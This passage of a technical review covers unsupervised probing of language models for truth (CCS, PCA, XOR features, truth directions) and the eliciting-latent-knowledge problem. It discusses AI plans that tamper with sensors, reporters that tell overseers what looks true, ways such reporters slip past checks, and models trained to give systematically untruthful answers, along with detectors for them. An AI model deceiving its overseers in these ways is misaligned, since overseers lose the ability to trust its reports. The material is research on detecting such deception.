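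With Chinchilla, the standard prompt gave poor accuracy. Both longer prompts improved it, especially for PCA and k-means, and the plots showed true and false answers separating more clearly. Including the professor in the prompt made little difference, since the literal prompt also helped. The other models did not show this pattern consistently. T5-11B stayed near chance with most prompts, and the clearest gain for T5-FLAN-XXL came from k-means with the professor prompt.

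Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on an instruction to read questions literally. This is too strong as stated, because an instruction to avoid common myths is relevant to questions about common myths and may change how the model processes them. A good reading of the activations would then change too.

The researchers still needed the correct answers to tell that the longer prompts worked better. Someone using CCS on questions with unknown answers would have three different classifiers and no principled way to choose between them.

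### An unsuccessful search for political beliefs

The same researchers also looked for cases where CCS discovered a group's beliefs without a prompt describing the group. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and hoped to find probes that followed that stance. Instead they got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

They offered several possible reasons. The hypothesis could be wrong, Chinchilla could be too weak to notice the pattern, their code could contain a bug, or the probes may not have carried over from the training statements to the statements used to interpret the probes. Most of the team still gave the original idea a 90 to 95% chance of being right, and one member gave it 75%, but they were less confident than before the experiment.

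This failure matters because the beliefs of real groups are a much more realistic source of confusion than "Banana" and "Shed". The successful experiments show that a feature can displace truth when a researcher makes it prominent, but not how often ordinary text contains a feature that prominent.

### How a linear probe can find "Banana"

When the results were published, Sam Marks doubted that the first result was possible. A probe that only detects the planted word gives both texts of a pair the same output, which the consistency term penalises. A consistent probe must also respond to the attached answer, and normalisation is supposed to remove that information.

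The solution is that the probe doesn't use the planted word or the attached answer separately. It uses their exclusive-or (XOR), as the Alice and Bob example for Theorem 1 did:

| Planted word | Attached answer | Word is "Banana" ($b$) | Answer is "negative" ($n$) | Output the probe needs ($b \oplus n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
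| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two outputs for each pair add up to one, and both are fully confident, so the loss is zero. CCS then averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. For "Banana" this gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and for "Shed" it gives (0 + 0)/2 = 0. The probe computes the XOR, but its final answers depend only on the planted word.

Normalisation removes $n$ but not the XOR. The value of $n$ is 0 in every "positive" text and 1 in every "negative" text, so subtracting each group's average leaves 0 everywhere. The XOR is 1 in half of the texts in each group, so both averages are 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from every value leaves the ones and zeros as far apart as before.

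PCA and k-means find the XOR for the same reason. They work on the difference between the two texts of a pair, in which the planted word cancels out because it is the same in both. The XOR does not cancel:

$$(b \oplus 0) - (b \oplus 1) = 2b - 1$$

This is +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. Truth behaves in exactly the same way. If $c$ is 1 when the review is positive, the attached answer is correct when $c \oplus n$ is 1, and the difference is $2c - 1$. So if the model represents the two combinations along directions $\mathbf{t}$ (for truth) and $\mathbf{w}$ (for the planted word), the difference for pair $i$ is

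$$\Delta_i = (2c_i - 1)\,\mathbf{t} + (2b_i - 1)\,\mathbf{w} + \text{other differences}$$

If the two directions are perpendicular and the other differences are small, PCA finds the sentiment of the review when $\mathbf{t}$ is longer and the planted word when $\mathbf{w}$ is longer. A linear CCS probe can reach a loss close to zero along either direction, so the outcome can depend on its starting weights, which fits the split between runs.

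In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the relevant XOR has an ordinary meaning, which is whether her word and the attached word differ. It is easy to see why a language model would represent that, but harder to see why it would represent the XOR of "Banana" and "negative".

### Testing whether models represent such combinations

Marks published the tests in January 2024 in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. In the main test, city statements began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected the XOR of the name and the negation. The result held when Marks moved the name to the end of the statement. It also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", a setup close to the original experiment.

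To test whether a network with thousands of activations contains almost any combination by accident, Marks shuffled the numbers within each set of LLaMA's weights. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the statistical properties of its weights. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect the name and the negation, since the same word still produces the same input every time. But they could no longer detect the XOR better than the 75% baseline that a probe gets by computing "or", which agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. The shuffled network also had no direction for the truth of the statements.

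This is useful evidence that the XOR depends on something the model learned, but the tests used only about 3,000 statements, fewer than the 5,120 activations for each one. Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which led readers to question the method. Marks suggested that splitting such a small dataset had created opposite patterns in the training and test halves, and repeated the tests with 10,000 texts.

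### How strong the combinations are

If models represented every XOR as strongly as the original features, ordinary probes would fail in a way they usually don't. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe with labels, using only statements that begin with "Alice:". In this data, "true" always has the same value as the XOR of "true" and "begins with Bob", so the probe learns both directions. On statements that begin with "Bob:", the XOR has the opposite value from "true".

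Let $s_a$ be the distance between true and false statements along the truth direction, and $s_x$ the distance along the XOR direction. A simple probe weights each direction by its distance, so the gap between its scores for true and false statements is

$$s_a^2 + s_x^2 \;\text{ on "Alice:"}, \qquad s_a^2 - s_x^2 \;\text{ on "Bob:"}$$

If the two distances are equal, the gap on "Bob:" is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR is half as strong, the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 (taking $s_a$ as 1), and the probe still works.

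Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked fine on "Bob:" statements, which suggests that this XOR is relatively weak. Probes trained on statements without a negation worked less well on negated ones. The plots are consistent with this. Negation showed up along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

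A weak XOR can still dominate CCS because using normalised contrast pairs removes stronger features. For a probe trained with labels on single texts, the planted word is a strong feature and its XOR a faint one. In the pair differences, the planted word cancels out and normalisation removes the overall effect of the attached answer. Besides the XOR, what remains is mainly truth and other combinations of the same kind. The high scores of PCA on "Banana" and "Shed" are evidence that the XOR was the strongest remaining feature in Chinchilla, since PCA uses no labels and can't memorise a random sorting of the reviews.

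### Why a model would contain them

The shuffled-weights test is evidence against chance as the whole explanation, but chance may still contribute. One commenter passed artificial inputs through ten random network layers and found XORs in the output only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

Another suggestion is interference. Suppose one component of the network carries information about both the name and the negation. When both are present, it can represent each less fully, so the network represents "Alice" slightly differently in a negated sentence. A probe can detect this small, regular difference and use it to compute the XOR. If so, small models should show the effect too. But when readers looked for XORs in Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million weights, they beat the 75% baseline only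 at the last layer and only at one point in training.

The model could also compute many combinations because some of them are useful. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so computing extra ones might help. Negation is a good candidate for a useful combination, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement and the model has to represent that reversal.

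Computing many combinations may cost less than it seems. The XOR of two yes-or-no features follows directly from their "and":

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

A model that represents $a$, $b$ and "$a$ and $b$" along separate directions therefore also represents the XOR. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer can approximate the "and" of every pair of $m$ features with about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features there are almost 500,000 pairs, while $1{,}000^{2/3}$ is only 100. The network is a mathematical construction, so the proof shows that a network this small exists but not that training finds it.

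In the main set-up of *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to output the "and" of every pair of 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons, and each learned to connect to every input with one of two weights, a small positive one or a larger negative one. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, which respond differently to the four combinations of values. A weighted sum of the classes' responses can reproduce any rule for the two inputs, including XOR, although the network was trained only to compute "and".

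Some rules are easier to read from the network than others. We can calculate from the typical neuron values Newgas reports that reading the XOR takes weights more than twice as large as reading one of the original inputs. A penalty on large weights would therefore push a probe towards the original inputs. This fits Marks's finding that XORs are present but faint. However, the method depends on few inputs being on at once. When ten or more were on at a time in the same set-up, the network began to shift towards cruder solutions.

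The explanation Marks gave the most weight is that the model may represent many useful features that each correlate slightly with a combination such as "Alice and not", and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks was not satisfied with it, because nearly perfect probes would need either a great many such features or a few unusually clean ones. For CCS, the cause matters less than whether the XORs exist. Knowing the cause could help if it offered a way to tell truth apart from accidental combinations, but none of these explanations does so yet.

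### Checks for a new method

Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. Together with Marks's tests, they suggest the following procedure:

- Plant a feature that has nothing to do with the answers, and score every probe against both the correct answers and the planted feature. A score of 50% on the correct answers could otherwise mean either that the probe found nothing or that it found the wrong thing perfectly. Raising the strength of the feature in steps shows how much distraction the method can take.
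- Add a person who is wrong about one known subject, and use other subjects to decide which side of the probe means "true". Express the person's view in different words from the attached answers, so that a probe can't succeed by matching words.
- Write several reasonable prompts before looking at any correct answers, and report the results for all of them. Choosing the best prompt afterwards uses labels that a real user wouldn't have.
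- Report every random seed. If half of the runs score 100% and half score 0%, their average looks like guessing.
- Train one probe with labels and leave another untrained. If the labelled probe succeeds where the unsupervised method fails, the information was in the activations and the method missed it.
- Repeat the search on a network with shuffled weights. If the same classifier works there too, it relies on the words in the prompt and not on anything the model has learned.

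A method that fails these tests is not reliable, but one that passes could still fail on a feature nobody thought to plant. Even a simple pattern could go unnoticed, for example if most questions with one answer happen to begin with "What" and most of the others with "Why".

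## How many directions pass as truth

A search that accepts several features could still be useful if there were only a few of them. In December 2022 Collin Burns, first author on the CCS work, proposed a plan based on his expectation that a language model would consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. On a random question, it helps a model to represent whether an answer is true, and perhaps whether a person would believe it, but seldom what Bill Gates would think of it. A method like CCS could list these features by finding one, then repeatedly looking for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with those already found. If the model's own belief is on the list, a few more bits of information would identify it. Burns usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would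 be manageable.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Neither side had counted the features.

### Random probes and successive probes

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He began with untrained probes with random weights. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when he kept the better of each probe's two readings, compared with about 52% for guessing.

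One very salient feature is enough to explain this. Suppose truth moves each pair difference a fixed distance one way or the other along a single direction, and everything else is Gaussian noise spread over many directions. If truth accounts for a share $v$ of the total variance, the average accuracy of random probes is about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{v}}{\pi}$$

which equals 75% when $v$ is one half. Burns also took the result as a sign that truth is salient, though he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. He added that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four errors out of five.

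Roger then trained 20 CCS probes one after another, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. Each probe's direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, so it couldn't reuse any of them. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes. The drop was especially small for UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

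Choosing one direction out of 20 would take only 4.3 bits. But in earlier experiments that he didn't include, Roger had found that combinations of these directions often work too. If each of the 20 is either in or out of the combination, there are $2^{20}$ possibilities, about a million. He concluded that finding the right direction takes at least 20 bits, many more than Burns expected.

Some CCS probes also fit Burns's idea of a truth-like feature poorly. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text. They often rated both answers to a question true, or both untrue. Their accuracy stayed high because they usually gave the right answer the higher score.

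### Removing one direction

Roger's third test used labels to find the average activations of true texts, $m_{\text{true}}$, and of false texts, $m_{\text{false}}$. He then removed the direction that joins the two averages from every text:

$$u = \frac{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}{\lVert m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}} \rVert}, \qquad \phi' = \phi - (u^{\top}\phi)\,u$$

After this, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS doesn't find this direction, since removing the CCS direction lowers accuracy by only about a point.

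Orthogonal probes can use the same information, which is how 20 of them can work even though removing one direction makes them all fail. Roger gives an example in reply to a comment. Suppose every true text has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Any single activation then separates true from false perfectly, and the directions of the individual activations are all orthogonal. But removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) sets every activation to zero, so no probe can tell the texts apart.

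The removal test is too weak to show that the model has only one truth-like feature in any practical sense, though Burns thought it suggested this. Removing the direction gives true and false texts the same average activations, and standard training of a linear probe with labels then gains nothing from any remaining direction. One commenter built artificial data with two dimensions that each predicted the label, and after the same removal no linear classifier had decent accuracy. A model with one direction for accuracy and another for popular belief could give the same result.

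### Whether the probes give the same answers

Burns's main reply was that many directions may encode the same classification. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many planes will divide them equally well. The 20 bits would then mostly distinguish between probes that classify every text the same way.

Comparing the probes' answers question by question would test this. Two probes with 91% accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 84% of the questions and both be wrong on less than 1%. If they encode the same classification, they should agree on nearly all the questions and both be wrong on about 9%. Roger didn't report these figures. Another commenter asked whether averaging the 20 probes would help. That would be an easier version of the same test, because averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones. Roger expected little improvement.

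A later measure also takes the data into account. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ with

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In Roger's example, any two single activations have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a weighted cosine of 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on definitions ranked empirical facts almost perfectly even though its direction was nearly orthogonal to that of a probe trained on those facts.

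A better count would therefore require uncorrelated scores, as Burns first suggested, instead of orthogonal directions. But the researcher would then need questions on which the candidate features disagree about half the time. If human opinion matches the truth on 90% of a balanced set of questions, the two have a correlation of 0.8, and a search for uncorrelated features would exclude human opinion after finding truth.

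### What the consistency term contributes

Burns's plan uses logical consistency to keep the list short, so it matters whether consistency has much effect on what CCS finds. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA and another simple method, applied to the pair differences, reached about 97 to 98% of CCS's accuracy in the original experiments. Measured by accuracy above the 50% minimum, they achieved about nine-tenths of CCS's gain.

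The agreement Farquhar and colleagues found between CCS's and PCA's answers is weaker evidence. The two methods agree more often than independent methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$, which would agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of questions. But any two methods that both do better on easy questions would also agree more often than that.

PCA also uses more consistency than it seems to. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

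$$E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2] - 2E[s^+ s^-]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, similar to how CCS rewards confidence. The last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, similar to how CCS rewards consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit this way of splitting the variance to Belrose and colleagues.

They also trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one of the two terms in the CCS loss removed. With only the confidence term, average accuracy on five datasets ranged from 81% to 100%, compared with 87% to 100% for full CCS. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Any direction along which the activations barely vary gives both texts a probability near 0.5, which satisfies the consistency term without distinguishing true from false. The confidence term moves the search towards directions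 with high variance.

Consistency still helps in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored only 51% to 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92% to 98%. Truth appeared in the second or fourth component rather than the first, which is the direction that varied most. A search that maximised only the last term of the formula, $-2E[s^+ s^-]$, scored 93% to 99% on the same data.

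This search also produces a list of orthogonal directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) for how strongly the two texts of a pair oppose each other along it. One direction stood out for Amazon reviews, and two stood out for COPA, a dataset about the likely causes and effects of everyday events. The first COPA direction followed whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the second picked the correct answers with 70% accuracy. An ordinary dataset therefore contained a feature that was stronger than truth, though nobody had planted it, which makes the "Banana" experiment look less artificial. A researcher can use the eigenvalues to see that the data contain several candidates, but not to tell which one is truth.

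### Truth directions in newer models

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 train their probes with labels, so they show which directions a model contains but give less evidence about which of them an unsupervised search would find. Many report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. Those probes scored only around 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please the user or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks a general truth direction.

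They then extracted orthogonal directions one at a time. The first five worked in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. The five general directions could all encode the same classification, for the same reason as Roger's 20. The specialised ones are better evidence of separate features, because they give different answers on other domains.

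*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a statement in the prompt is true. Probes trained on one of three factual question sets worked on the other two but mostly failed on biology and mathematics, and probes trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh. These failures are stronger evidence than the angles between the probes' directions. The paper describes most of the directions as nearly orthogonal because their cosines are below 0.5, but two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value near 0.5 would be a substantial overlap.

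Transfer can also fail within a single subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that learned to judge statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Transfer also depended on the layer: a probe trained on affirmative statements misjudged nearly every negated one in layers 4 to 10, but worked on both in the middle layers. A count of truth directions at one layer may therefore not hold at another.

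The closest of these studies to an unsupervised search is Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. It takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and finds the main direction of their activation differences, much as PCA does. Someone must know the facts to write the pairs, but the search doesn't use which sentence is true. These are the AUROC scores on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

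| Statements | Main direction alone | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many about obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini concludes that one direction captures less of the truth when the model doesn't know the facts. The first two rows support this only weakly, since the gap between the columns grows only from 0.051 to 0.062. The third row is clearer evidence that one direction isn't enough for very mixed material. When the pairs included both affirmative and negated statements, the main direction aligned with negation, with a cosine of 0.96, and was only slightly related to truth.

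None of these scores shows which directions the model uses. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of up to five orthogonal directions that change a model's "Yes" or "No" verdict on simple facts. Adding a direction should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one. Random mixtures of all five directions changed 100% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 100% with two directions but only 27% with five.

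The larger models thus have at least five directions that control these answers, but the directions may not represent truth. A direction that only made the model more likely to say "Yes" would pass both halves of the test. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish the two explanations, because a direction for truth should then push the answer towards "No".

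## Whether a feature is the model's own view or a simulated agent's

A highly accurate probe may still be tracking what a well-informed person would say instead of the model's own view. The Alignment Research Center described this problem a year before CCS, using the example of a security camera.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's recordings and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos can look just as good.

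To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the plan tampers with the camera. To extract this information, the researchers add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

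At least two quite different reporters would do well in this training. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v$ the video and $a$ the plan. The reporters compute

$$R_{\text{direct}} = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{human}} = H(v, a)$$

The direct translator uses a function $T$ that converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, $T$ checks whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses a function $H$ that computes what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

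When people can tell what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer and have the same training loss. They differ only when a plan fools people, and the training data can't contain correct labels for those cases. Human mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator. If 2 of 100 training labels are wrong, the direct translator disagrees with those 2, while the simulator matches all 100.

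A consistency test like that of CCS doesn't help here, and can even give the wrong reporter a lower loss. Suppose the predictor's internal state implies an 80% chance that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video would be 95% sure it is still there. The direct translator gives "The diamond is in the vault" a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.8, for a CCS loss of 0.04. The human simulator gives them 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.0025.

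The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another way to exclude the simulator, by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that would look the same to a person, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers then vary with the internal state without reporting what the state means.

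These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters ordinary training would find.

### Why a language model might contain many simulators

In the camera example, the reporter has to learn to simulate a person. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a language model probably represents many people's beliefs already, because doing so helps it predict what they will write.

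Tests of logical consistency can't exclude the beliefs of a simulated agent who reasons carefully, because such an agent's views are consistent even when they are wrong. The model's own views may be less consistent, since the team doubts that any system could do all the computation that full consistency requires.

If the simulated agents were all ordinary people, questions that only experts can answer would distinguish most of them from the model. But the team expects powerful models to simulate other AI systems too, including some as capable as themselves. A model with harmful goals might contain a very accurate model of an AI with good ones. It might even represent an agent that is almost identical to itself but wrong about the one point under investigation, since imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a normal part of reasoning. Such an agent would agree with the model on everything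 else, so no number of questions on other subjects would tell the two apart.

The problem also affects people who want accurate predictions and don't care whose view they get. Two well-informed simulated agents could agree on every question with a known answer but disagree about an important future event.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Several experiments show that models represent the beliefs of characters in a text. Researchers know much less about whether a model represents many agents at once when the text mentions none of them, and whether those representations are salient enough for a search to find. The work with Alice's planted opinions shows that a probe can follow a character's opinions when the prompt makes her prominent, but a simple match between words could explain the clearest result.

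### Few active features, or a simple truth

Burns expected only a few truth-like features to be active on any one question, and he suggested a way to choose among them without labels. If a model has more knowledge than people do, it will be able to answer some questions that they can't. On those questions, a feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%.

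This would work when people know that they don't know. It would fail in the camera example, where a person sees a diamond on the screen and is confident but wrong. It would also fail if the rival were a simulated AI that is just as confident as the model.

Burns made a separate proposal for the case of a simulated AI with harmful goals. Such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those of an honest system. A researcher who had found both sets of representations could compare them. Burns described this as a rough sketch, and it depends on the model simulating the lies in enough detail to represent them as lies.

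He also guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing further. If he was right, those models had no separate view of their own, so the early CCS experiments couldn't have tested whether the method finds a model's own view rather than a human's.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2021 report, replied to Burns that the main question is how simply a model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, a linear probe can read it off, while a reporter that calculates what would look true to people needs much more computation. A preference for simple probes would then exclude most rivals, with or without labels, and stricter consistency checks could rule out the rest. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth will be simpler than the alternatives for at least some time after models pass human level.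 Burns gave a probability of about 75 to 80% that such models will represent truth much as current ones do, or that developers could easily modify them to do so. Christiano was less sure what to expect once models understand things that people don't, because he saw no clear reason for them to represent the truth of ordinary sentences so simply.

Preferring simple probes rules out a rival to truth only if the probe itself has to compute the rival's answers. If the language model already computes what a typical person would say and represents it along one direction, a linear probe can read that direction as easily as it can read truth. Christiano's reply is therefore strongest for systems like the camera predictor, which may not need to model human opinion, and weaker for models trained to imitate human writing.

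### Whether a pretrained model has a view of its own

Farquhar and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Chinchilla, which had only learned to predict text. Another objection, from a reader of their work, was that such a model consists entirely of simulations, so it has no hidden view to discover. The nearest thing would be a kind of average human opinion, which the model then adjusts to fit the particular writer. The reader expected to find that average about halfway through the layers.

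Further training doesn't necessarily give a model a single view either. The reader suggested that a chatbot is a narrower range of simulated characters, which might include both a helpful assistant and its opposite.

One of the researchers replied that even a pretrained model could combine what it has learned to simulate agents that never appeared in its training data. He agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation. The team had planned to study how coherent beliefs develop during such training, but ran into the problems with CCS first.

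This objection doesn't help the unsupervised methods, because it implies that what they were supposed to find doesn't exist. The objection is weaker if "knowledge" means only the accurate information in a model's weights, as Farquhar and colleagues use the word, since a pretrained model clearly has plenty of that. But under this definition, searching for knowledge means searching for the most accurate feature, and it no longer matters whether that feature belongs to the model or to a simulated expert.

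### What would change the researchers' minds

Five of the researchers gave their own estimates when they published the work. They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly useful for making AI systems safe, and about 70% confident that the same would hold for unsupervised methods based on consistency in general. They listed three results that would make them substantially more optimistic:

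- evidence from inside a network that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- an unsupervised loss with a strong logical argument that it identifies the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has found

The team thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in a distinctive way, but they tried and failed to think of a property that would distinguish it. They thought such a difference was less likely if a model is nothing but simulations.

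### Models trained to give two different answers

The experiment closest to a direct test uses models whose output differs in a known way from what they can compute. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob".

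Bob makes a different mistake in each of the 12 datasets. In the addition task, where the model judges whether a sum is right, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 17 + 25 = 52. He judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is positive, and whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not". The researchers took eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights and trained a separate copy of each on every dataset, which gave 96 models.

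They then trained linear probes, mostly with labels, on prompts containing "Alice". On these prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe learns. On prompts containing "Bob", the two answers differ, so a probe that learned the correct answer should stay correct, while one that learned to predict the model's output should make Bob's mistakes.

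The probes usually stayed correct in the middle layers but sometimes matched the model's output in later ones. A natural explanation is that the model first works out the right answer and then changes it to suit the character, which resembles what the reader of the CCS work had expected. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, by taking the earliest one where the probe's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of its maximum across layers.

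They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to give correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, a probe trained on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

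In a harder test, probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple answers and the model is untruthful about difficult ones. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. Probes recovered a larger share of this gap in more capable models.

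The unsupervised methods did less well, as these percentages of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions show:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, on contrast pairs | 75 | – |
| PCA on pair differences | 54 | 36 |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |

Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can answer. In this experiment, adding those questions made both methods much worse, possibly because the larger dataset contains both characters and therefore more features that the methods could find instead of truth.

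The unsupervised methods rarely switched to following the model's output, which was an advantage. If a CCS probe worked on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too. Labelled probes transferred less predictably and needed a careful choice of layer. But the unsupervised methods were very sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none of it when the format varied. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct brought the recovery back up to 52%.

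### Detecting that something is unusual

A user may not need the right answer if a warning is enough. Mallen and colleagues tested this with a detector that had seen no untruthful examples. For each question, they collected the probe's outputs at all layers into a list $x$. They fitted a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the lists from Alice's easy questions, and measured how far a new list was from that pattern:

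$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

A large distance means the probe's outputs vary across the layers in an unusual way. This would happen if the middle layers represented one answer and the last layers another. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94 using labelled probes and 0.90 using CCS.

The detector could be reacting to the name "Bob", which never appeared in the examples used to fit it. The results give some evidence against this. Detection was close to perfect on most datasets but clearly worse on three where the models' answers for the two characters hardly differed. A detector reacting to the name should have done equally well on those. A third character who also answers correctly would be a useful control, because a good detector should not react to her.

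### What the two characters cannot settle

The experiment shows that a model can keep a readable representation of the correct answer while it outputs a different one. A probe trained with correct labels did almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.867. If the model stopped representing the correct answer whenever it gave an untruthful one, a probe would be useless against untruthful answers.

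But the researchers chose both answer rules, and the rule for Alice was always to be right. The probes may have found either what the model takes to be true or what Alice would say, since the two are the same by design. To separate them, researchers could train the model to have Alice make a few mistakes of her own on subjects it knows well, and check whether the probes reproduce those mistakes.

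Bob is also easy to rule out, because looking for the word "not" is a shortcut that nobody would mistake for a well-informed view of the world. The argument about simulated agents is most worrying for agents whose beliefs are nearly as accurate as the model's, and this experiment includes none.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, then tested them on Alice's. These probes did not follow the model's output either. The researchers take this as more evidence that the model represents knowledge independently of the character. But if the probes still predicted Bob's answers on Alice's prompts, then Bob's answers persist across contexts just as the correct ones do, and persistence alone would not identify the model's own view.

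### How models separate a character's belief from reality

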